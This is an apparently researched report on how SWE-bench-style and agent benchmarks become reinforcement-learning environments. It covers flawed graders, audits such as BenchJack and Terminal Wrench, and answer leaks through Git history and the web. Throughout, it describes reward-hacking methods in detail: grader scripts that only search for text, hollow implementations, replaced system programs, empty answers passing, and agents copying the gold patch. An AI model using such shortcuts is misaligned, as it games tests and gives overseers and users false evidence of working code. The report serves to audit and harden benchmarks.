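Badertdinov and colleagues also recognised that flawed tests and vague issues would penalise an agent for correct work. They couldn't have people review all 21,336 tasks, so they trained a model on the grades that OpenAI's reviewers had given for SWE-bench Verified and used it to label the tasks. On 413 held-out examples, the model agreed with the human grade for test fairness 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always giving the more common grade. For issue clarity, it agreed 79 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for always giving the more common grade. The labels are weak evidence about any single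 task. The dataset includes them, but users must decide which tasks to remove.

The second version extended the method to 20 programming languages. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, report how many pull requests remained after each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 |
| Change tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
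| In a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Build, run and have a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

This version fixed some known weaknesses. It runs a project's whole test suite, which would catch the patches Wang, Pradel and Liu had identified that failed tests elsewhere in the project. Repeating each run three times also exposed 970 tasks with unstable results, which would sometimes reward and sometimes punish the same patch.

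Three language models judge whether each issue is clear, and the pipeline discards the task unless all three approve. They rejected one task in five but probably missed many unclear issues. When the team tested the same prompt on issues that OpenAI's reviewers had graded, it caught only 10 percent of the issues the reviewers had flagged, although the reviewers had also flagged 83 percent of the issues it caught. Requiring three approvals presumably catches more unclear issues than that.

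The team also ran seven models on 300 of the tasks and read the failures. Some tests required names that the issue never gave, and some issues depended on web pages the agent might not be able to open. A language model then labelled every task for such problems. In a sample matched for programming language and size of change, GLM-4.7 solved 34 percent of the tasks labelled clean within three tries and 6 percent of those labelled problematic. The labels therefore seem to identify real flaws, although some problematic tasks may just be hard. Like OpenAI's 2024 review, they mainly concern correct work that fails. Tests that accept wrong work attract less notice, because nobody has a reason to investigate when a model passes.

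The release also includes more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests that had no GitHub issue. A language model wrote the descriptions for these tasks after seeing the patch. Of 509 such descriptions tested, 23 percent revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4 percent explicitly revealed the solution. Badertdinov and colleagues describe this part of the release as lower-confidence material. They did not train a model with reinforcement learning on either part, so their work gives no direct evidence of how the remaining faults affect training.

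Multi-SWE-RL had a closer link to a benchmark because the same group released it alongside Multi-SWE-bench, as a first multilingual set for reinforcement learning. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, and experts check its tasks by hand.

Training on Scale-SWE, another set of real GitHub tasks, raised a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from 22.0 to 64.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026). The same paper compares older sets under matched conditions and finds SWE-smith slightly less useful than the much smaller SWE-Gym, which it presents as evidence that real tasks are better than synthetic ones. Yang and colleagues had reported the opposite order. Their model trained on 500 SWE-smith attempts scored 28.2 percent, against 20.6 percent for a model trained on 491 SWE-Gym attempts, but the two models used different agent software. Neither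 comparison establishes how much real bugs matter, and both judge the training sets by SWE-bench score.

### From a merged pull request to a grader

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Universe, the largest set with a detailed public description, for Alibaba's Qwen models. To illustrate how it was built, suppose a date library crashes on 29 February, and a developer has merged a pull request that fixes the crash and adds a test for that date.

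A language model first splits the pull request into a fix patch, which changes the library, and a test patch, which adds the test. If there are no tests, the pipeline discards the pull request. Otherwise it restores the library to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch, so the code includes the new test but still has the bug.

A building agent then works inside a container, a sealed software environment that others can copy and run. It installs whatever the library needs and writes a short grading script, `evaluation.sh`. When the script ends, it returns a number to the operating system, conventionally zero for success, and that number becomes the reward signal. The script can run the developer's test, but if that test is awkward to start, the agent may write a new one.

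The agent has one command that applies the fix patch and another that removes it. The script must return a failure on the old code and a success on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent sees what went wrong and writes another version, for up to 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6 to 94 percent.

Chen and colleagues noticed that an agent can satisfy the check without testing anything. In the date example, it could write a script that searches the library's source code for the line the developer added. The script would fail before the fix, when the line is missing, and pass afterwards, as the check requires. If a training run used this script as its grader, a model could earn the reward by pasting the line into a comment.

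To catch such scripts, a language model inspects each one while the agent is still working and rejects those that only search text. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that satisfied the fail-to-pass check for 85.0 percent, but only 77.8 percent also passed the inspection. About one in twelve of its apparently valid graders was therefore a fake, compared with about one in twenty for the Qwen model that the team trained for this job. An agent that builds environments can exploit a weak check just as an agent that trains in them can. The inspector is also a language model and may miss cleverer fakes.

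The team selected about a million pull requests from 33.3 million and ran the pipeline on them, which produced 717,122 tasks. They added 90,571 tasks from pull requests without issues, for a total of 807,693.

### What the fail-to-pass check leaves untested

A grader that runs the code can still have the same faults as SWE-bench's tests. In the date example, a test for a single leap day passes the check, even though it would accept a patch that handles only that day. A test that calls a new function named `is_leap` also passes, even if the issue never mentions that name, because the check counts any failure of the old code, whatever the cause.

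SWE-Universe's acceptance rule also doesn't require any pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken behavior that already worked. The developer's test file may contain some, but a script that runs only one new test satisfies the rule. That script would accept a patch that fixes the issue but breaks another feature.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data still include vague task descriptions, containers that don't match the stated requirements, and tests that don't fit the task. They built another agent to judge task quality, which agreed with human labels in 78.7 percent of cases. SWE-Universe has 38 times as many tasks as SWE-rebench, and the agent rated about the same share of them as good. With that error rate, though, it could have missed a difference in quality.

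| Training set | Tasks | Source of the bug | Source of the tests | Source of the task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Pull requests | Developers | GitHub issues |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Commits | Developers or a generator | Language model |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Injected on purpose | Developers, before the bug | Language model |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | Pull requests | Developers | GitHub issues |
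| SWE-rebench V2, main part | 32,079 | Pull requests | Developers | GitHub issues |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | Pull requests | Developers or the building agent | Issues, or pull request text |

### Imitation, reinforcement and ranking

Developers trained many models on these sets without reinforcement learning. They use the tests in several ways, and a test that wrongly passes or fails a solution causes different problems in each.

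Imitation learning uses the tests to select training examples. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 SWE-smith tasks, often more than once, and 36 percent of the 17,906 attempts passed. They kept at most three successful attempts per task, because too many easy examples made the trained model worse. They then trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to reproduce the remaining 5,016 trajectories. The trained model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, scored 40.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from about 7 percent before the training.

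A false positive here adds a wrong fix to the training examples, and the student learns to write code like it. A false negative does little harm, because the developers only throw away a good attempt. The student never searches for weaknesses in the tests, so it can pick up a shortcut only if the teacher used one.

Reinforcement learning removes both protections. The model learns from its own attempts, so it can find shortcuts that no teacher showed it, and training makes it less likely to repeat attempts that failed. One example is DeepSWE, a coding agent trained on R2E-Gym in 2025 (the company Datacurve published a benchmark with the same name in 2026). Masud and colleagues classify its reward as test-based correctness. In R2E-Gym, a program generated some of those tests and a language model wrote the task descriptions, so the accuracy of DeepSWE's rewards depended partly on the quality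 of those tests and descriptions.

In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused SWE-Gym more directly, taking 593 of their 817 training environments from it. They paired an attempt that passed all the tests with one that failed, and trained the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. If the tests pass a bad patch and fail a good one, this trains the model to prefer the bad one. Their largest model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4 to 22.4 percent. Imitation alone on the same tasks reached 20.8 percent, and with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, the difference is too small to show that reinforcement was better.

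Developers do remove some bad training signals. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen researchers had the model attempt each SWE-Universe task and left out those that were too hard or too easy. This filter should remove many tasks whose tests reject every honest solution, but it would keep a task whose tests accept some wrong patches, because that task would seem moderately difficult. Reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32 to 42 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark in nine programming languages other than Python.

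After training, an agent has no hidden tests for a new problem, but it can write many patches and submit the one that a second model rates best. Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym's tests to label 2,636 trajectories as successes or failures, then trained such a model to predict the label. Using it to choose among 16 attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6 to 32.0 percent. Perfect selection would have scored 42.8 percent, the share of tasks on which at least one of the 16 attempts passed.

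Jain and colleagues combined a learned judge that ranks patches with a model that writes new tests for each problem. Each method alone levelled off at about 43 percent, and together they reached 51. DeepSWE also uses such a judge. A judge trained on wrong patches labelled as successes will tend to rank similar patches highly. But the judge does not change the agent, so its mistakes do not accumulate over training as they can in reinforcement learning.

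SWE-RL rewarded textual similarity to the gold patch instead of running tests, so any pull request could serve as a training task. But this reward makes different errors than tests do. Suppose the gold patch changes `<` to `<=` in a long function, and the model's patch matches it except that it writes `>=`. The model's patch would score high because the texts are nearly identical, but the program would be wrong. A correct repair in another file would score poorly. Yang and colleagues call this kind of reward superficial, and it seems a worse measure of correctness than even weak tests. SWE-RL's best result, 41.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, also relied on tests after training to choose among up to 500 attempts.

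### Use by model developers

By 2026, several large developers had described similar pipelines. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 environments made from real issues in thousands of repositories. The environments cover nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby. For each task, the pipeline extracts fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as SWE-bench does.

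GLM-5's developers based the pipeline on RepoLaunch, an agent that installs a project and works out how to run its tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced RepoLaunch to build a benchmark without the manual work that SWE-bench and SWE-Gym had needed. A later paper, *RepoLaunch* (2026), presents it as a tool for making both benchmarks and training data. A systematic error in RepoLaunch would therefore affect both.

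Such errors can occur in the code that reads test results. A language model writes this code in both the GLM-5 and SWE-rebench V2 pipelines, so parsing errors like those Yu and colleagues found in SWE-bench could recur in training sets. SWE-Universe mostly avoids parsing by relying on the test script's exit code.

*GLM-5* describes two precautions against unfair failures. The developers add requirements to the task text so that a correct solution will match what the tests expect. During reinforcement learning, they also record why each attempt failed and exclude attempts where the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's attempts are still valid, they repeat some of the valid ones to replace those excluded. Otherwise, they drop the whole group. Neither precaution affects wrong patches that pass the tests.

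The Qwen Team writes in *The Verification Horizon* that GitHub-issue tasks have become a major source of synthetic coding data for foundation models, and cites work by the developers of Kimi, GLM-5 and the code editor Cursor. Chen and colleagues say the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the same test to graders, which must distinguish the code before the fix from the code after it. They put the collections of commercial developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi at 10,000 to 100,000 tasks, with the technical details undisclosed. Outsiders can't inspect the tests in these collections, so evidence about their flaws has to come from public sets and from what the companies choose to report.

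It is harder to say how much these tasks improved the companies' models. The SWE-Universe paper reports that Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 75.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified after training that included the paper's tasks, but gives no score for the same model without them. In a smaller but more informative experiment, the team collected 500,000 passing trajectories from another Qwen model and trained on them, and the trained model's score rose from 50.3 to just over 61 percent.

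### Screening out the benchmark

Builders who train on SWE-bench-style tasks and report SWE-bench scores need to show that they haven't trained on the test. Most of the academic sets do this by excluding whole repositories. SWE-Gym uses 11 projects outside SWE-bench's 12, SWE-smith removes all 12, and Da and colleagues collected no issues from them. Jain and colleagues lost 44 percent of their tasks when they removed the overlapping repositories, and trained on the remaining 4,578.

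SWE-Universe has a narrower rule that removes pull requests overlapping with known benchmarks. As stated, it would allow other pull requests from Django or SymPy, so a model could practise on the same projects that the benchmark uses and learn how their code and tests work. Yang and colleagues showed that this kind of practice can improve a model on particular repositories with only a small loss elsewhere.

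Removing individual pull requests can also leave the answers in the training data. Suppose a benchmark task comes from a bug that Django's developers fixed in 2021, and a training task uses a version of Django from 2023. Even with the 2021 pull request removed from the training set, the 2023 code contains its fix, and the agent can read it while working on another task. Excluding the whole repository prevents this. The Qwen Team also prunes later commits from the repository's history, but that alone would not remove the fix, because the fix is older than the training task.

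Even completely excluding the 12 projects from the new training tasks does not affect the public code that the base model was trained on earlier. SWE-bench has been public since 2023, and Badertdinov and colleagues suspect that this has inflated some models' scores on it. They therefore run a separate benchmark of 294 tasks and keep adding new ones, to test models on problems that appeared after their training.

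Fresh tasks help only if they are newer than the training data, and large collections make that harder to guarantee. SWE-Universe draws on pull requests from 2021 to 2025 in almost 53,000 repositories. A builder can screen a training set against existing benchmarks, but a later benchmark built from pull requests of those years may include tasks that are already in the set, and only the developers of the trained model could check.

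## 2025 and 2026, terminal, web, desktop and tool-use benchmarks follow

Many agent benchmarks cover tasks other than patching code, such as configuring a server, finding a price on a website, editing a spreadsheet or changing a customer's flight. They grade the files, database records, short answers or other results the agent produces. Developers have turned these benchmarks into training environments too. Some trained on the benchmarks' own tasks, which most developers who built training sets from GitHub issues had taken care to avoid.

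### Command-line tasks

Terminal-Bench, released in May 2025, tests agents on command-line work, from system administration to machine learning. Each task has an instruction, a container and a test script. When the agent stops, the script checks the container's state, such as whether a file has the right contents or a service responds.

Terminal-Bench's developers were surprised when people began using it for reinforcement learning, according to the *Motivation* page for Harbor, the software they built next. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained with reinforcement learning, running its rollouts in Harbor with the Terminal-Bench team's reference agent. Its released model's name refers to SWE-smith, so at least some of the tasks were apparently injected bugs in the new format, not Terminal-Bench's own tasks.

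Training on the benchmark itself is also easy. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models, lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 among the task sets its reinforcement learning recipes support. Anyone who trains a model on those 89 tasks and then reports its score on them is testing it on its training data.

Terminal-Bench's main structural weakness is that the agent and the tests share a container, so an agent with broad permissions can alter the programs the tests rely on. Whether a training run has the same weakness depends on how its developers set up the grading, which is not known for the OpenThoughts-Agent tasks.

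### Websites and desktops

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. If the task is to find information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, using text rules or a language model. If the task is to change something, the grader checks the resulting page or the site's contents.

*WebAgent-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on WebArena's own tasks. Training used 647 of the tasks, with the benchmark's pass or fail result as the reward, and testing used the other 165, which people had verified. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 8.5 to 44.8 percent on the test tasks.

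One of WebArena's text rules requires only that the expected words appear somewhere in the answer. If the right answer is a small number, a rambling reply that mentions many numbers can pass. Training on this rule could reward such answers, and because the test tasks use the same kinds of rules, the habit would also raise the test score. There is no evidence that this happened in *WebAgent-R1*, but its training run kept the benchmark's rules, and the human verification covered the test tasks.

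OSWorld gives an agent a virtual desktop with ordinary office and system software. Each of its 369 tasks has a script that checks the final state, such as a saved document or a changed setting. *ARPO* (2025) trained a model on a filtered subset of these tasks, using OSWorld's scripts for the reward. It also stored successful attempts. When every new attempt at a task failed, it added a stored success to them so the model had something to learn from. This helps with hard tasks, but a wrong attempt that passed once could be stored and reinforced repeatedly.

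OSWorld's scripts sometimes rely on information from the machine that the agent controls. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 73 percent on OSWorld without solving any task. Their audit came after the *ARPO* training, so the researchers who trained that model could not have used the audit's findings to repair the scripts.

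### Customer service and everyday apps

In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent must follow the company's policy and can use tools to read and change its database. After the conversation, the grader compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts.

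*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that this grader accepts empty answers. If a customer demands a refund that the policy forbids, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. An agent that always did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

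If such a task were used in training, a careful refusal and an empty reply would earn the same reward, and both would earn more than an honest attempt with a mistake. Tasks that require a change would still penalise doing nothing, so the effect depends on how many tasks of each kind the training set contains.

*APIGen-MT* (2025) used tau-bench's tools and policies to generate new tasks and conversations, then trained models to imitate the successful conversations. It is not known whether any of the new tasks accept an empty answer. This flaw would matter less in imitation training than in reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates conversations learns to give empty answers only if the examples contain them.

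AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. The agent writes code to operate them, and tests check that the databases contain every required change and no unwanted ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), by researchers at Apple, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld's training split. The trained model beat OpenAI's o1 by 9 percentage points on the benchmark. The audits described below did not include AppWorld, so they don't show how reliable its tests are.

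| Benchmark | Training use | Tasks used in training | Grader in the training version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | *OpenThoughts-Agent* | New tasks in the same format | Not known to have been checked |
| WebArena | *WebAgent-R1* | A split of the benchmark's own tasks | Kept the benchmark's rules |
| OSWorld | *ARPO* | Some of the benchmark's own tasks | Kept the benchmark's scripts |
| tau-bench | *APIGen-MT* | New tasks with the same tools and policies | Not known to have been checked for empty answers |
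| AppWorld | Apple's 2025 paper | The benchmark's training split | Kept the benchmark's tests, which have no known flaw of this kind |

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

The Berkeley group turned its audit into an automated tool called BenchJack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* BenchJack runs a coding agent, Claude Code, on a benchmark's source code. The agent works out where a submission's output reaches the grader, looks for eight classes of flaw, and writes an exploit that raises the score without solving the tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and can use only information and actions available to a model being evaluated.

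| Class of flaw | Main flaw in |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| The agent can reach the answers | WebArena, MLE-Bench |
| The grader runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench, NetArena |
| The agent's answer can influence a language model judge | None |
| Text matching is too loose | WebArena |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench |
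| The grader trusts results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | None |

The tool reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit scored close to 100 percent. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks differ too much for one method to pass them all.

These scores show what an attacker who can read the grader's code could achieve, so they don't measure how often models cheat. The 219 flaws also vary widely in severity, and many cannot be exploited alone. Most affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and those that affect the whole benchmark matter more for training. A loose test corrupts the rewards for one task, but a flaw in a shared environment may expose every task to the same trick. A model that finds the trick on an easy task can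 then use it on all the others.

Flaws that affect a whole benchmark are also harder to remove. Wang and colleagues had another coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs that let the agent and grader share an environment, which small code changes cannot fix.

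WebArena and OSWorld did much better. After at most three rounds of patching, BenchJack could no longer exploit either. So far, the repaired graders have been shown to resist only the tool that helped repair them, but someone who trains on these tasks today doesn't have to accept the original flaws.

### Attacks on 1,968 terminal tasks

BenchJack's near-perfect scores don't show how many tasks a model could cheat on without seeing the grader, which it usually can't see in training. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested this on five collections of terminal tasks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task's instruction, hid the test code, and told the models to pass the tests without doing the work.

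The models passed in 4,848 attempts. A language model judged 3,632 of these, or 75 percent, to be hacks and the rest legitimate. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no errors by the judge. They concluded that 323 of the 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent, were hackable.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, describe the released dataset and give more detail on the method. They first ran more than 40,000 trials, which left 395 candidates, and then attacked those candidates more thoroughly. Their slightly different count of hackable tasks is 331, divided as follows:

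| Collection | Tasks | Hackable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |

The collections overlap, so there are only 1,860 distinct tasks. Nearly three quarters of the hackable ones come from SETA, which the CAMEL-AI project built to provide more environments for terminal agents. It is the largest collection in the audit and the most similar to a training set, but its rate of hackable tasks is close to Terminal-Bench's. SETA's size therefore doesn't seem to have made its tests much worse, although it did lead to many more bad ones.

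Bercovich and colleagues classified most of the hacks, 2,243 of the 3,632, as hollow implementations, which pass the tests without interfering with the grader but contain no real logic. A later paper by the same group describes an agent that had to write a program to monitor disk health. The agent ignored the diagnostic data and wrote a program that guessed each disk's health from its file name, such as "healthy_ssd". Moving the tests to a separate container would not catch this program, because it passes the tests as written.

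Only 428 hacks, or about 12 percent, involved replacing or altering system programs. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, which the tests checked by running a standard program that lists them. Some agents replaced that program with one that printed the expected list. Others faked the software packages or the display process, so fixing one of these weaknesses would have left the other two.

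### Why the counts differ

The reported share of hackable tasks has changed with each paper. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22 percent, were hackable in what appears to be the same audit. It counts 47 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the earlier paper counted 13. Both papers list the same three models and 3,632 hacks, which suggests that only the method of counting tasks changed.

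Stronger attackers raise the rate further. Zeng and colleagues also selected 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a model could solve legitimately. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had taken part in the first audit, and two newer models three attempts to cheat on each task:

| Model | Tasks hacked without seeing the tests | Tasks hacked with the test code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% |
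| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% |

This largely explains the gap between BenchJack's result and the 16 percent from the first terminal audit. Nearly every task has the weaknesses, but a model that cannot see the tests has to guess where those weaknesses are. Stronger models guess better, so a training set can become less safe with each new generation of models.

All of these attackers had instructions to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that a language model reviewed 142 passing Terminal-Bench 2 submissions from ordinary use and judged four of them wrong, or about 3 percent. A model at the start of training probably behaves more like the agents that produced these submissions than like the attackers, though that can change as training rewards its shortcuts.

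### The same task files in evaluation and training

Harbor, which the Terminal-Bench team developed after the benchmark, can carry a flawed grader from evaluation into training. It stores each task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script that writes the reward, and it offers many well-known benchmarks in this format. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines an attempt at a task as "a rollout that produces a reward", and the same command can run an evaluation or generate rollouts.

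Other software connects these folders to a training algorithm. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how this works in TRL, the company's library for training language models. For each rollout, TRL starts the task's sandbox, gives the model the instruction and runs the model's commands. It then runs the task's tests once in that sandbox and uses the resulting number as the reward for GRPO.

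With TRL's default reward, a false positive in a benchmark's tests becomes a false positive in training, without anyone copying or rewriting the grader. The tests also run in the environment where the agent has just worked, so training keeps what BenchJack identified as Terminal-Bench's main flaw. Harbor can run a task's tests in a separate container, as Zeng and colleagues did in their repairs, but someone has to set this up for each task.

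Researchers already use Harbor for both training and evaluation in the same project. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) describes using it to collect examples for imitation, run GRPO rollouts and evaluate the models, with AppWorld among the benchmarks. The training framework rLLM similarly lets developers use the same agent code for evaluation and training.

Training, unlike evaluation, requires the exact tokens a model produced and their probabilities. *Polar* (2026) describes Harbor as designed for evaluation first and adds a proxy that records this data. The proxy changes only the connection between the agent and the model, so the tests and their flaws stay the same.

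Shared software can spread repairs as well as flaws. If Harbor's developers correct an error in how it converts a benchmark, such as leaving project history within the agent's reach, everyone who updates gets the correction. Repairs to individual tasks spread more slowly. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). A training set copied from version 2.0 keeps the old tests until somebody replaces them. Researchers also often keep using one version of their software so that others can reproduce the results. The OpenThoughts-Agent team did this with Harbor in February 2026, so later improvements to Harbor did not affect the team's run.

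### Training sets named after benchmarks

Companies also sell new tasks modelled on benchmarks. Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, a catalogue of datasets that AI developers can license, includes sets called Terminal Bench, SWE Atlas, SWEAP Pro, Tau 3 and RLI. The Terminal Bench set consists of hard command-line tasks in containers with automatic graders. The catalogue describes the RLI set as training for "hillclimbing Scale's RLI", or raising a model's score on Scale's own benchmark of freelance work.

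Scale says it keeps its training data separate from benchmark test sets. If so, a customer's model will not have seen the test questions, which prevents the most direct form of contamination. But the separation doesn't fix weak graders, because a new command-line task can have the same kind of loose test as an old one. A model trained on many such tasks could learn shortcuts that also work on the benchmark.

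According to the catalogue, automatic graders make the results of its Terminal Bench set reproducible. That is useful, but a test that wrongly accepts a program that doesn't do the task will accept it every time. The Tau 3 set may improve on tau-bench in one respect, because its graders check the agent's steps as well as the outcome. Checking the steps could distinguish a proper refusal from an empty reply if the graders require the agent to look up the booking and explain the policy.

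Scale also selects tasks that the best current models fail. Developers want hard tasks for training, but models also fail tasks because the tests are unfair. Selecting for failure can therefore increase the share of bad tasks unless someone checks them. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

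Bercovich and colleagues found the first of their hackable tasks while reviewing a benchmark. They write that the growing market for environments pushes suppliers to deliver quickly, often without searching thoroughly for loopholes. Scale's catalogue gives no error rates for its graders, so a customer would have to try to hack the tasks and check whether the graders accept correct solutions to find out how reliable the rewards are.

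## September 2025 to 2026, solutions left within the agent's reach

Better tests can't stop an agent from copying the gold patch, so whoever builds the task has to remove the fix from everything the agent can read.

### Where the answer remains

The fix can survive in the project's history, which is recorded by a program called Git. Each commit in that history points back to the one before it, and named markers called refs point to the newest commit on each line of development. Restoring the old files doesn't change these refs. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent training at the software company Snowflake, reports that the main ref in such tasks typically points thousands of commits past the bug. The command `git log --all` follows every ref, so it lists the fix even without a network connection.

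An agent with internet access can find the fix in the original pull request, the project's current version, or a later release. Some websites also host copies of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the gold patch.

Installing a Python project often leaves further copies of its source code in build folders, package archives and caches. If a builder installs the finished project and then deletes the part that the agent should write, those copies may still contain it. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents recovered code this way.

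### The report on SWE-bench

In September 2025, five researchers reported on SWE-bench's issue tracker that agents had looked at a repository's future commits during evaluation. The maintainers replied that they had mistakenly thought their software already removed those commits. They said that only recent models seemed to use the leak, in a tiny fraction of runs. They apparently based that estimate on a quick search, since nobody had an automatic way to check old trajectories.

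The maintainers then released new task images (the packaged environments in which agents work) without the later history. They did more cleanup in early 2026, as Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the company behind the code editor Cursor. Old images that people had already downloaded, including Cursor's copies, still contained the later history.

The repair also didn't reach related benchmarks. In May 2026, Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, described the same leak in several of them in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. They found later commits in Multi-SWE-bench and in SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Someone had reported the SWE-bench Pro leak the year before. SWE-PolyBench's developers had cleaned its published images but not the code that builds them.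 SWE-bench Multilingual still had tags, a type of ref that can lead to the fix.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found the SWE-bench Pro leak in its own test runs and patched the version that runs in Harbor. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that Harbor's official images may remain vulnerable.

Liu and colleagues trained on R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They report that most of this training data still came with unpruned Git history, although SWE-bench Verified was clean by then. The training sets were built with SWE-bench's method for making tasks, but without its later fix.

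### Retrieved fixes in evaluations

To measure how often agents use such leaks, Jain had a language model read 731 trajectories in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" effort setting, attempted SWE-bench Pro. Jain gave the auditing model the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. In 57 percent of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the repository's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts.

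Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and almost all network access blocked. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when the environment was sealed. It therefore seems to have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself when it had to. The estimate is rough because scores vary between runs and the restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate help. Still, the result shows that an agent often looks up an answer it could have worked out.

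The leaks also distorted comparisons between models. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, in percent:

| Model and effort setting | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

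Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard environment but by only 6 in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from whatever was removed in the sealed environment.

The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. Agents tried to find the fix more often when Jain's prompt told them to work without stopping. Sometimes the environment led agents to search for it. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

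Liu and colleagues ran a smaller audit on SWE-bench Pro with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 60 trials in each setting:

| | History and network open | History pruned, network blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 39 | 30 |
| Used a leak | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fix in the history | 17 | 0 |
| Fetched source code over the network | 7 | 0 |

All 19 trials that used a leak succeeded, and they made up almost half of the 39 successes. Some used more than one route, and in 13 the agent read the tests from the original fix. With only 60 trials, the 15-point difference in score could be due to chance, but the difference in leak use, 19 trials against none, could not.

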